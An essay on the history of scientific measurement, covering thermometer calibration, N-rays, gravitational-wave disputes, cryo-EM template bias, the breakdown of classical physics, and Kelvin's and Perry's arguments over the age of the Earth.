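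Thermometers filled with different liquids disagree. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are all marked 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, with evenly divided scales, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26 when the mercury reads 50. In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water. On his scale of 80 degrees, equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should have given 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton denied this, and nobody could settle the matter without a thermometer.

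Laplace argued for air instead, using the false theory of caloric. He assumed that particles of caloric repel one another, and reasoned that the pressure of a gas is proportional to ρ²c², where ρ is its density and c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule. He also argued that temperature is proportional to ρc². Together, these imply that pressure is proportional to ρ times temperature, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature. His conclusion is very nearly correct for air, but people who doubted caloric had no reason to accept it.

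In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimental physicist, looked for a test of thermometers that required no theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of one kind could give the true temperature only if they agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass |
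|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 200.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | not given |

Two air thermometers passed the test. He filled one to a pressure of 763 mm of mercury at the freezing point and the other to 583 mm, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. He still used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, but those tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result.

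Regnault's test could show that a type of thermometer was bad, but not that one was right. If air expanded unevenly as it warmed, but always in the same way, his thermometers would have agreed just as well. According to the NYU notes, he never showed that air expands in proportion to temperature. He might also have found two kinds of thermometer that were each consistent but disagreed with one another. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes what followed as gradual correction. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the theory of heat engines and revised his definition when the theory changed. His experiments with James Joule then connected this definition to actual gas thermometers. Scientists had relied on a standard they could not fully justify in the work that later let them correct it.

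### Taking away the cause

In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. Observers detected the rays by eye in a dark room, where a small spark or a faintly glowing screen seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. Dozens of scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect.

The American physicist Robert W. Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and saw no sign of N-rays. Blondlot claimed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, and he located its lines by moving a narrow glowing strip across it. He reported their positions to a tenth of a millimetre, although the beam came through a slit a few millimetres wide. During one set of readings Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the readings continued as before. Wood published this in *Nature*, and N-rays soon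 disappeared from physics.

Wood did not need a theory of N-rays, the glowing strip or human eyesight, because if the prism produced the spectrum, removing it would make the spectrum disappear. Blondlot also did not know the prism was gone, so his expectations could still shape his readings and he had no chance to adjust them. The method is limited in astronomy, because an observer cannot remove Jupiter to see whether the four spots beside it disappear. The observer can still point the telescope at Mars, where a flaw in the lenses should produce the same four spots. Even a successful removal proves little about the nature of the cause. If the lines had vanished with the prism, Wood would have learned that the prism mattered, but not that a new radiation was passing through it.

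### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that no such test can settle the matter when the phenomenon itself is in doubt. Scientists judge a result correct if a good instrument produced it, and they judge an instrument good if it produces correct results. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He thought scientists end it through negotiation, driven by such things as their careers, social interests and the expected usefulness of a result for later work, rather than through a reasoned judgement of the evidence.

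Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in the geometry of space and time that general relativity predicts. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung up heavy aluminium bars that a passing wave should cause to vibrate very slightly. From 1969 he reported that widely separated bars had responded at the same moment. Six other experiments found nothing. Collins argued that if nobody knew whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, nobody could tell whether Weber's detector was good and the other six bad, or the reverse. The critics could send a pulse of known energy into their bars and detect it, but such a pulse was only a substitute for a gravitational wave, and perhaps a poor one.

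The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's claims. The critics had exchanged data and computer programs and checked one another's results. Their method of analysis detected test pulses that Weber's method missed. In case his method was better suited to real waves, they also applied it to their own data, and still found nothing. Weber had also reported false coincidences created by a programming error, and coincidences between two detectors whose data came from times four hours apart.

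Franklin admits that no formal rule told physicists how many such faults are too many, and he calls the outcome a reasoned judgement. He also argues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the case is unusual because the substitute signal is clearly adequate in most experiments. Collins himself had found, in studying attempts to build a type of laser, that there was never any doubt about when one was working.

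The four-hour error seems to be the strongest evidence against Weber, because it does not depend on any theory of gravitational waves. Waves of any kind cannot produce coincidences between recordings from different times. If his analysis found coincidences there, it could find them where there were no waves at all, just as Blondlot found lines where there was no prism. The test pulses are weaker evidence, and Collins has a point about them. Much more sensitive detectors of a different design recorded gravitational waves in 2015, and these were far too faint for Weber's bars to detect.

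### Einstein from noise

Many modern instruments need a lot of computation to produce an image, and the computation can add what researchers expect to see. In cryo-electron microscopy, biologists freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with electrons. Each copy barely stands out from the noise, so a program finds, aligns and averages the copies, which should cancel random noise and leave the molecule. But to align the copies, the program may compare each one with a template, a picture of what the molecule is expected to look like.

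*Einstein from Noise* (2024) analyses a case with no molecule, in which the template is a photograph of Albert Einstein and the images are pure noise. The program shifts each image to match the photograph as closely as possible, then averages the shifted images. The average looks like Einstein, although without the shifts it would approach a blank.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose each noise image is a row of 100 random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the template is a row with one bright spot in first place. The best match is always the shift that moves the largest number to first place, where numbers that fall off one end return at the other. The largest of 100 such numbers is about 2.5 on average. The average of many shifted rows therefore has about 2.5 in first place and about −0.025 everywhere else, so it shows the template's bright spot even though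 the rows contained only noise.

Averaged noise comes to resemble a whole photograph in a similar way. An image is mathematically a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The averaged noise keeps the template's waves in the same positions but with different strengths. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) credits this result to Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, and studies the same bias for rotations and for flat projections of solid objects, which are closer to what microscopists deal with.

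Bias can also enter before the alignment, when a program searches a picture for patches resembling a template and keeps the best matches. *Structure from Noise* (2025) examines such programs. They find structure even in pictures of pure noise, because they discard the patches that do not fit. *Semi-automated selection of cryo-EM particles in RELION-1.3* notes that critics raised this danger over a disputed structure of the protein that HIV carries on its surface. According to the review *Emerging Themes in CryoEM*, the resulting structures can be wrong but very reproducible. Two laboratories, or two AI systems, that start from the same template can therefore arrive at the same wrong structure.

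Running the program on noise is a check like Wood's removal of the prism, because any structure that appears cannot have come from a molecule. Some laboratories avoid using a template. *Shotgun EM of mycobacterial protein complexes during stationary phase stress* describes how one group let a program look for blobs of any shape, and chose a staining method that made the molecules stand out more. They did not want to pick the molecules by hand, because in their experience people choose the symmetrical ones that they recognise. Researchers who do need a template can blur it heavily first, so that any fine detail in the final structure cannot have come from it.

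## Why did classical physics fail at extreme temperatures, wavelengths and speeds?

Around 1900, physicists measured heat radiation at very long wavelengths, solids at very low temperatures and electrons moving close to the speed of light. These conditions were new for classical physics, meaning the mechanics, electromagnetism and theory of heat developed by the end of the nineteenth century. Formulas that had worked well until then gave badly wrong predictions, much as Law A did for the spring under a 50 kg weight.

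### A ratio that controls the error

Dividing Law B by Law A gives 1 + 0.0002 × load², with the load in kilograms. Law A omits the second term, which is negligible when the load is small. Many false theories are accurate for the same reason. They omit a term whose size depends on a ratio, called the controlling ratio here, which is tiny under ordinary conditions.

The error in Newton's mechanics depends on v²/c², the square of a body's speed divided by the square of the speed of light. Newton's momentum is mass times velocity, which special relativity multiplies by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), or roughly 1 + v²/2c² at low speeds. For an airliner flying at 250 m/s, the correction is about one part in three trillion, but an electron at nine-tenths of the speed of light has 2.3 times the momentum that Newton's formula gives.

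People who know only the false theory usually can't tell where it will fail, just as Bradley couldn't when he observed the stars shifting. Newton's mechanics, for example, contains no special speed to compare 250 m/s with, so someone who knows only that theory can't judge whether 250 m/s is slow enough for it to work.

### Wien's law and the long waves

A black body absorbs all the radiation that falls on it. Gustav Kirchhoff argued in 1859 that such a body, when hot, gives off a spectrum that does not depend on what it is made of. Experimenters approximate a black body with a heated cavity that has a small hole. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for the intensity I at each wavelength λ and absolute temperature T. Physicists later compared it with two others, and in modern notation the three are:

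Wien: I = Aλ⁻⁵ × e⁻ˣ

Rayleigh–Jeans: I = Aλ⁻⁵ × 1/x

Planck: I = Aλ⁻⁵ × 1/(eˣ − 1)

A is a constant, and x is the controlling ratio hν/kT, where h is Planck's constant, ν is the frequency of the radiation, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With the wavelength λ in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and the temperature T in kelvins, x is about 14,388/(λT). When x is large, the −1 in Planck's formula hardly matters, and the formula is close to Wien's law. When x is small, eˣ − 1 is nearly x, and the formula is close to the Rayleigh–Jeans law. Planck's formula is correct, and the table shows the errors in the other two at 1500 K, the temperature of a furnace glowing yellow-orange.

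| Wavelength (µm) | x | Wien ÷ Planck | Rayleigh–Jeans ÷ Planck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (green light) | 19.2 | 0.999999995 | 11,000,000 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.99 | 25 |
| 8.5 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| 51 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.10 |

Wien's law is almost exact for visible light but gives only about a sixth of the true intensity at 51 µm. At first experimenters measured mostly at short wavelengths, where the formula fitted so well that most physicists thought the problem was solved, according to *The Ultraviolet myth* (Bomark and Renstrøm, 2024). In 1899 Max Planck derived the law from electromagnetism and thermodynamics and told the German Physical Society that it had to be true.

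At about the same time, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim were measuring at longer wavelengths at Berlin's Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the national standards laboratory. Between 4 and 8.5 µm they found systematically more energy than Wien's law predicted. According to *I didn't reflect much on what I was doing*, a history of Planck's discovery, Planck responded in March 1900 with a new argument for the law, based on a plausible hypothesis that later proved false. He still hoped that nobody would confirm the discrepancy.

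Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum settled the matter that autumn by measuring much further into the infrared. They used the method of residual rays, in which radiation is reflected several times from crystals that reflect one narrow band of long waves strongly and other waves weakly. Little except that band remains, and with rock salt it lies near 51 µm. *The invention of the quantum energy concept according to Planck* reports that their measurements covered wavelengths of 30 to 60 µm and temperatures of 200 to 1500 °C.

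Under Wien's law, the intensity at long wavelengths such as 51 µm levels off as the body gets hotter, because the factor e⁻ˣ can never exceed 1. Heating a cavity from 200 to 1500 °C should therefore raise the intensity by only about 55%. Planck's formula gives a nearly fivefold increase, and no plausible error in a thermometer or detector could hide the difference.

Rubens visited Planck on Sunday, 7 October 1900, and told him that at long wavelengths the intensity rose in proportion to temperature. Planck found his formula the same day. He worked with U, the average energy of imaginary electrical oscillators in equilibrium with the radiation, and asked how 1/T changes as U increases. In modern notation the known cases were:

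Wien's law, for short waves: d(1/T)/dU = −k/(hνU)

Energy proportional to temperature, for long waves: d(1/T)/dU = −k/U²

Planck looked for a simple expression that would turn into each of these in the right conditions, and chose

d(1/T)/dU = −k/[U(hν + U)].

The expression reduces to Wien's case when U is much smaller than hν, because the bracket is then nearly hν, and to the long-wave case when U is much larger. Integrating it gives U = hν/(eˣ − 1), which leads to Planck's law of radiation.

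On 19 October, at the meeting where Kurlbaum reported the measurements, Planck (1900), in *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*, conceded that Wien's law was at most a limiting case, whose simple form came only from a restriction to short wavelengths and low temperatures. He had derived the law himself, but the derivation relied on an assumption he had chosen that led to the accepted formula. The exponent in Wien's formula already contained the ratio of frequency to temperature, but physicists had no reason to think the formula would fail when that ratio was small.

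Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901) compared several formulas with the data in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*. Planck's and one other fitted excellently, and they preferred Planck's because it was simpler. Planck's formula also fitted later measurements at even longer wavelengths (*Quantum effects in plasmas*, 2026).

Wien's law was badly wrong at 51 µm, but the error went unnoticed for so long because nobody had needed the law there. Rubens had gone into the far infrared for a different reason. According to *Beyond the infrared* (2022), Heinrich Hertz's demonstration that light is an electromagnetic wave had led Rubens to explore the gap between infrared light and electrical waves. The instruments he built for that purpose turned out to be what a test of Wien's law required.

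### The ultraviolet catastrophe came later

Physics World's *Max Planck* calls it a myth that Planck introduced energy quanta to escape the "ultraviolet catastrophe", the classical prediction that a hot body should radiate infinite energy at short wavelengths. The dates also contradict this story, which many textbooks repeat.

The classical prediction comes from the equipartition theorem, which gives every independent way a system can vibrate the same average energy, kT. Short waves fit into a cavity in many more ways than long ones. If each way has energy kT, the intensity grows without limit as the wavelength shrinks, and the total is infinite. In June 1900 Lord Rayleigh used the theorem to propose a law for long waves. But he knew that equipartition failed in general, and he multiplied his result by an exponential factor like Wien's, which removes the infinity.

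Rayleigh published the formula without that factor in 1905, when James Jeans was also working on it. That year Einstein argued that classical physics led unavoidably to this law. Bomark and Renstrøm date general acceptance of his conclusion to around 1910, and Paul Ehrenfest coined the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911. In 1900 Planck had not accepted equipartition as a fundamental principle, and *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) points out that he was not worried about short waves, because Wien's law worked well there.

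Planck introduced quanta to justify a formula that already fitted the measurements. In December 1900 he recovered the formula by dividing the energy of the oscillators into portions of size hν, so that he could count the ways of distributing it. He later described this as a purely formal assumption to which he had given little thought. According to Physics World, he came to believe around 1908 that classical physics could not accommodate it.

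The long-wave measurements that overthrew Wien's law therefore did not refute classical physics. At 51 µm the classical Rayleigh–Jeans formula is only 10% too high. It fails at short wavelengths, where it predicts that a brick at room temperature would shine in green light about two million times as brightly as a real furnace at 1500 K. Everyday experience already showed that bricks don't do this, but physicists had no agreed argument that classical theory predicted it. Extrapolation can expose a false theory only after someone has worked out what the theory predicts in the new regime, and here that took longer than the measurements.

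### Solids in the cold

The specific heat of a substance is the heat needed to warm a given quantity of it by one degree. In 1819 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit multiplied the specific heats of 13 elements by their atomic weights and got nearly the same number each time. In modern terms, warming a mole (a fixed number of atoms) of any solid element by one degree takes about 6 calories. The equipartition theorem later explained this value. Each atom can vibrate in three directions with an average energy of kT in each, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A mole therefore holds 3RT, where R is k times the number of atoms in a mole, so warming it by one degree takes 3R, or 5.96 calories.

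Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, used Dulong and Petit's simple rule to correct the atomic weights of caesium, uranium and indium, as *The Field Theory of Specific Heat* (2019) recounts. Dulong and Petit's own data may have been less reliable than they looked. *The strange case of Dr. Petit and Mr. Dulong* (2018) observes that at least two of their atomic weights were badly wrong, yet multiplying them by the specific heats gave results close to the modern values.

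Carbon was the stubborn exception. The specific heat of diamond falls steeply below about 1000 K, and at room temperature it is only a quarter of what the rule predicts. In 1907 Einstein applied Planck's formula to the vibrations of atoms in a solid. If an atom can take up energy only in steps of hν, and kT is much smaller than one step, most atoms take up none. His specific heat is

C = 3R × x²eˣ/(eˣ − 1)²,

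with x = hν/kT as before, where ν is now the frequency at which the atoms vibrate. For small x this is 3R, the classical value. Einstein treated the frequency of diamond as adjustable, and his fit makes hν/k equal to 1310 K, according to *Albert Einstein as the father of solid state physics*.

With that value, the formula gives 87% of the classical specific heat at 1000 K, 25% at 300 K and 0.035% at 100 K. A solid whose atoms vibrate at a tenth of diamond's frequency still has 98% of the classical value at 300 K. Heavy atoms and weak bonds make vibrations slow, so most metals obeyed Dulong and Petit's rule at room temperature. Diamond's light, tightly bound atoms vibrate so fast that room temperature is already cold for it. Whether conditions are extreme depends on the controlling ratio, so room temperature can be extreme for one material and ordinary for another.

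Walther Nernst and his collaborators measured specific heats at low temperatures and broadly confirmed Einstein's formula. At the first Solvay congress in 1911, a meeting of leading physicists on radiation and quanta, Einstein showed a figure in which the formula agreed well with Nernst's measurements. By then, however, as *Einstein's quantum theory of the monatomic ideal gas* (2010) describes, the agreement was already breaking down at the lowest temperatures, where the calculated specific heat fell faster than the measured one.

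Einstein had assumed that every atom vibrates independently at one frequency. Real atoms pull on their neighbours, so a solid also has slow vibrations in which many atoms move together, like sound waves. These have small energy steps, so they still absorb heat when it is too cold for the fast vibrations to do so. Peter Debye, and separately Max Born and Theodor von Kármán, included them in 1912. For diamond at 100 K, Debye's theory gives a heat capacity of about 1% of the classical value, about thirty times what Einstein's gives. Einstein was right about quanta, but his single-frequency assumption caused an error that did not show at the temperatures where he first tested his formula. His theory failed at lower temperatures within about four years of its publication.

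### Fast electrons

Electrons gave physicists their first chance to study matter moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Those in the cathode-ray tubes of the time reached about 0.3c, while radium shot out electrons at more than 0.9c. Electromagnetic theory implied that a moving electron is harder to deflect the faster it goes, as if its mass increased. How much harder depended on the theory. With β for v/c, the mass m of an electron deflected sideways, compared with its mass m₀ at rest, was:

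Abraham: m/m₀ = (3/4β²) × [((1 + β²)/2β) × ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1]

Bucherer and Langevin: m/m₀ = (1 − β²)^(−1/3)

Lorentz and Einstein: m/m₀ = (1 − β²)^(−1/2)

Max Abraham treated the electron as a rigid sphere and hoped to derive all of mechanics from electromagnetism. Hendrik Lorentz assumed that the electron contracts along its direction of motion, and reached the same formula for its mass as Einstein from a very different theory. Alfred Bucherer and Paul Langevin assumed that it contracts but keeps the same volume. Janssen and Mecklenburg (2004), in *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron*, show that in Abraham's and Lorentz's models the mass differs from its rest value only by terms of order v²/c², so both models approach Newton's law at low speed.

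| Speed (v/c) | Newton | Bucherer–Langevin | Abraham | Lorentz–Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.032 | 1.038 | 1.048 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.29 |

The German experimenter Walter Kaufmann placed a grain of radium bromide behind a small opening and sent the electrons through parallel electric and magnetic fields. The two fields deflected the electrons in perpendicular directions, and deflected slow electrons more than fast ones. The beam therefore traced a curve on a photographic plate, and each point on the curve corresponded to one speed and one mass. In 1902 Kaufmann announced that Abraham's formula fitted the results exactly. Lorentz then showed that his own formula fitted them too, so Kaufmann repeated the experiment with greater precision. According to *Variation of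 Mass with Velocity* (2012), he concluded in 1905 that his results were evidence against Lorentz's and Einstein's fundamental hypothesis.

Other physicists took this seriously. *Zur Stabilitätsfrage bei den Bucherer-Langevin-Elektronen* (Ehrenfest, 1906) treated Lorentz's electron as ruled out, but left open the choice between Abraham's electron and that of Bucherer and Langevin. Lorentz wrote that he was at his wits' end. But Planck reworked nine of Kaufmann's data points and found that the results were not decisive. Taken at face value, the data even implied electrons moving faster than light, which none of the rival theories allowed.

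Einstein responded to Kaufmann's experiment in a 1907 review article. According to The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, he remarked that the data agreed well with relativity for so difficult an experiment, but admitted that the deviations were systematic and well outside Kaufmann's error limits. He thought either Kaufmann had missed a source of error or the foundations of relativity were wrong, and that only more varied data could decide which. He gave the rival theories "a rather small probability" because their assumptions about the electron's mass did not come from a theory that covered a wider range of phenomena.

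Einstein turned out to be right, but a defender of a false theory could have argued the same way. Astronomers who believed in Vulcan also trusted a well-supported theory over an awkward measurement. Einstein's position was reasonable mainly because he accepted that further measurements could prove him wrong and said what kind were needed.

Later experiments used crossed electric and magnetic fields. In 1907 Adolf Bestelmeyer sent cathode rays through such fields and got a considerably different ratio of charge to mass, though he thought his measurement too imprecise to choose between the theories. In 1908 Bucherer used the same method on electrons from radium. He put the source between two silvered glass plates a quarter of a millimetre apart, with about 500 volts across them, in a magnetic field of 140 gauss. The plates were so close together that an electron could get through only if the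 electric and magnetic forces on it cancelled. For electrons crossing the magnetic field at right angles, this happens at a speed equal to the electric field divided by the magnetic field, about 0.48c here. In other directions the required speed is higher, so the direction in which an electron left the plates determined its speed. Beyond the plates, the magnetic field alone bent the electrons' paths, and the amount of bending gave their mass.

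Bucherer then used each theory to calculate the charge-to-mass ratio of an electron at rest. The right theory should give the same value from electrons of every speed. Lorentz and Einstein's formula came close to this, while the values from Abraham's drifted. Bucherer is unlikely to have misread the plates to fit a result he wanted, because he had proposed a rival theory himself. Bucherer (1908) also wrote to Einstein that the result had surprised him, since he had begun the work still trusting Kaufmann's measurements. But Bestelmeyer objected that some electrons might have reached the plate even though the forces on them had not cancelled. The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein notes that almost a decade passed before physicists had data they generally accepted, and these supported relativity.

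Even then the evidence was weaker than it seemed. In 1938 the physicists C. T. Zahn and A. H. Spees argued that the early deflection experiments could show only that mass increases with speed, not which formula was right. No deflection experiment was precise enough to settle that until 1940. By then physicists had other grounds for accepting relativity, including Karl Glitscher's 1917 analysis of the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines, which required the relativistic formula.

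The table of masses shows why physicists could reject Newton's constant mass much sooner than they could choose its successor. At 0.9c Newton's value is too small by more than half, and Kaufmann's first experiments were precise enough to show that it was wrong. Abraham's value differs from Einstein's by about a fifth at that speed and by only 3% at half the speed of light. Choosing between them again depended on precision, and physicists had to use instruments that nobody had been able to calibrate at such speeds.

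The first results from a new regime can be right or wrong. Lummer and Pringsheim's were right, though Planck had hoped otherwise. Within the year, Rubens and Kurlbaum confirmed them by a different method, at wavelengths six times as long, where the discrepancy was much larger. Kaufmann's results against Einstein's theory depended on a single arrangement of fields, and Bucherer contradicted them using a different one.

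## How was the conflict between physics and geology over the age of the Earth settled?

Kaufmann and Bucherer could test competing formulas on fast electrons, but nobody can repeat the cooling of the Earth. Nineteenth-century physicists therefore could not directly test the age they inferred from it. The evidence against their estimates came from geologists and biologists, whose theories required far more time than the physicists allowed.

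### Kelvin's cooling Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, assumed that the Earth began as molten rock, solidified at a uniform temperature and has cooled ever since. Rock gets warmer with depth, so heat must be flowing out. The longer the Earth has been cooling, the thicker its cooled outer layer is and the more gently the temperature rises through it. Kelvin could therefore calculate the Earth's age from the rate at which temperature rises with depth near the surface.

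The French mathematician Joseph Fourier had shown how heat spreads through a solid. If T is the temperature, t the time and z the depth,

∂T/∂t = κ ∂²T/∂z²,

where κ, the diffusivity, measures how quickly differences in temperature even out. For a solid that starts at temperature T₀ throughout and whose surface stays at 0 °C, the solution is

T = T₀ × erf(z/2√(κt)).

The function erf rises from 0 at the surface towards 1 at great depth, with an initial slope of 2/√π. The temperature gradient at the surface is therefore G = T₀/√(πκt), and squaring and rearranging this gives the age:

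t = T₀²/(πκG²).

In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin put the melting temperature of rock at 7,000 °F, about 3,900 °C. He took the temperature to rise by 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth, or 0.0365 °C per metre, and used the diffusivity of rocks near Edinburgh, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s. Then

t = 3900²/(π × 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0365²) ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds,

or about 96 million years. Kelvin's own figure was 98 million. Because the formula squares the temperature, a starting value of 10,000 °F doubled the age to 200 million years. He admitted that physicists were "very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures, and gave limits of 20 and 400 million years.

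Better data lowered Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. The physicist Carl Barus found that diabase, a rock similar to basalt, melts below 1,200 °C. A starting temperature a third of what Kelvin had assumed gives an age a ninth as great, which would have cut his figure to roughly 10 million years. But pressure raises the melting point at depth, and when the geologist Clarence King allowed for this in 1893, he got 24 million. Kelvin's own calculation in *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* (1895) gave a number close to King's. According to Braterman's *The Age of the Earth*, Kelvin eventually gave a range of 20 to 40 million years, "and probably much nearer 20 than 40".

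Kelvin had a separate argument based on how long the Sun could have shone. No chemical reaction could keep it shining for long, so he and the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that its energy came from gravity, released as the matter that formed it fell together. By modern values, a uniform ball with the Sun's mass and radius would release about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules in forming. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so this energy would last about 19 million years. A Sun denser at its centre would have released more, and in 1862 Kelvin thought it had probably shone for less than 100 million years.

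King wrote that the agreement between the calculated ages of the Earth and the Sun "throws the burden of proof" on anyone who used sediments to argue for a longer history, and Kelvin ended his 1895 article with that passage. But both calculations assumed that the Earth and the Sun had no undiscovered source of energy.

### What the geologists needed

Charles Lyell and his followers, the uniformitarians, explained the landscape by processes that people can still watch, such as rivers wearing down land and carrying it to the sea. The Scottish geologist Archibald Geikie estimated that the Mississippi lowers its basin by 1/6000 of a foot a year, according to *The Age of the Earth*, a *Nature* article of April 1895. At that rate, removing one kilometre of rock takes about 20 million years, and geologists knew of sediments many kilometres thick. Charles Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection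 also needed what he called "incomprehensibly vast" periods of time. Braterman reports that Darwin counted Kelvin among his sorest troubles and called him an "odious spectre".

Geologists and biologists had good reasons to think the Earth was very old, but no reliable way to say how old. Nobody knew whether rivers had always worn down the land at the present rate, or how fast species change. In 1867 Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay how long Scotland's landscape had taken to form. Ramsay could suggest no limit and accepted a billion years without hesitation. Kelvin was right to object to unlimited time, because an Earth that is steadily losing heat cannot have worked the same way forever.

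*Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth* (Burchfield, 1975) describes how most geologists at first didn't notice Kelvin's attacks because he wrote as a physicist. In 1868 he demanded "a great reform in geological speculation". The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley replied the next year that most geologists thought the Earth's cooling had made no practical difference during the period that the rocks record. He couldn't fault Kelvin's physics, though, and tried instead to show that evolution did not depend on Lyell's view of time.

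Many geologists accepted Kelvin's limit. Contemporaries widely considered him the greatest living physicist, and few geologists could follow his mathematics well enough to look for a mistake. They could also tolerate a limit of 100 million years, because many of their own estimates from the thickness of sediments came to about that figure. Those estimates were too low because geologists did not realise how much of the record was missing. Geikie (1902) still wrote in his textbook that the oldest sedimentary rocks were probably not much less than 100 million years old. The conflict sharpened again when physicists reduced the limit to 24 million years.

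### Perry's objection

The engineer John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, identified the main error in 1894. Friends interested in geology had asked him to criticise Kelvin's calculation. He thought it hopeless to expect a mathematical mistake from Kelvin, so he examined the assumptions. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter reconstruct his argument in *John Perry's Neglected Critique of Kelvin's Age for the Earth* (GSA Today, 2007). Kelvin had assumed that the Earth is rigid and has the same properties at every depth. Heat could therefore reach the surface only by conduction, which is very slow over long distances because heat takes four times as long to travel twice as far.

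The thickness of the cooled layer is roughly T₀/G, which is 3,900/0.0365, or 107 km. In Kelvin's model, all the heat lost in 96 million years came from this layer, and the remaining 6,300 km or so below it stayed at its original temperature. If heat moved more easily in the interior, the deeper rock would keep warming the layer from below, and the gradient at the surface would stay steep for much longer. Perry suggested that the interior might be at least partly fluid and carry heat by convection, in which hot material rises and cool material sinks.

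In his simplest model, a solid lid of thickness L covers an interior that convection keeps well mixed. The heat escaping through the lid equals the heat lost by the interior, whose temperature therefore falls as

T = T₀ × e^(−t/τ), with τ = RL/3κ,

where R is the Earth's radius. For a 50 km lid and the modern values that England, Molnar and Richter use, τ is about 3.4 billion years. If the interior starts at 1,300 °C, the heat flow through the lid begins at 78 milliwatts per square metre and takes about 2.3 billion years to fall to 40. They put the present flow that any such model has to explain at 40 to 80 milliwatts. In Kelvin's model, the same values give an age of 24 to 96 million years. The three geophysicists say in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) that Perry's model allows any age up to two or three billion.

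Perry first wrote to Kelvin privately, failed to persuade him, and published in *Nature* in January 1895. He had suggested both that convection might carry heat inside the Earth and that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock, but Kelvin's published reply dealt only with conduction. Kelvin cited new experiments in which some rocks conducted heat less well when hot and others showed practically no change. He also objected that Perry's first formula exaggerated the age, and Perry corrected it in a second letter, *On the Age of the Earth* (1895), with help from the physicist Oliver Heaviside. Kelvin was right on both points, but neither affected the argument from convection.

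Kelvin had already rejected a fluid Earth in an earlier attack on the uniformitarians, writing that no remotely probable hypothesis about "internal fluidity" could support their idea of an unchanging crust. His main evidence was the tides. The Moon and Sun pull on the whole Earth as well as the oceans, and he had calculated from the Earth's response that it must be about as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock could resist a force for a short time and still give way slowly to great forces acting over 10⁹ years.

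Perry compared rock with cobbler's wax, which Kelvin used to demonstrate how the ether might behave. Kelvin put a layer of the wax over floating corks and laid bullets on top. Nothing happened at first, but after a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. The tides show that the Earth is stiff over hours, but Kelvin wrongly assumed that it was equally stiff over tens of millions of years.

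Perry's objection was easy to find. By July 1895 a New Zealand newspaper, the *Tuapeka Times*, was reporting in an article titled "Geological Time" that the Earth might be enormously older than physicists had calculated. England, Molnar and Richter suggest several reasons for the objection's neglect. Biologists welcomed the conclusion but admitted that they couldn't follow the argument, and geologists probably saw a private quarrel between physicists. Perry revered Kelvin and did not press the matter. Nobody at the time could calculate convection in the Earth properly, so he could offer only rough models.

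### Radioactive heat did not rescue the geologists

Textbooks often say instead that Kelvin's answer was too small because he had left out radioactive heat. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radium gives off heat. The physicist Ernest Rutherford lectured on this in London the following year and saw Kelvin in the audience. By his own account, Rutherford got out of an awkward moment by saying that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age "provided no new source of heat was discovered". Burchfield also writes that radioactivity "destroyed the basis" of Kelvin's calculations.

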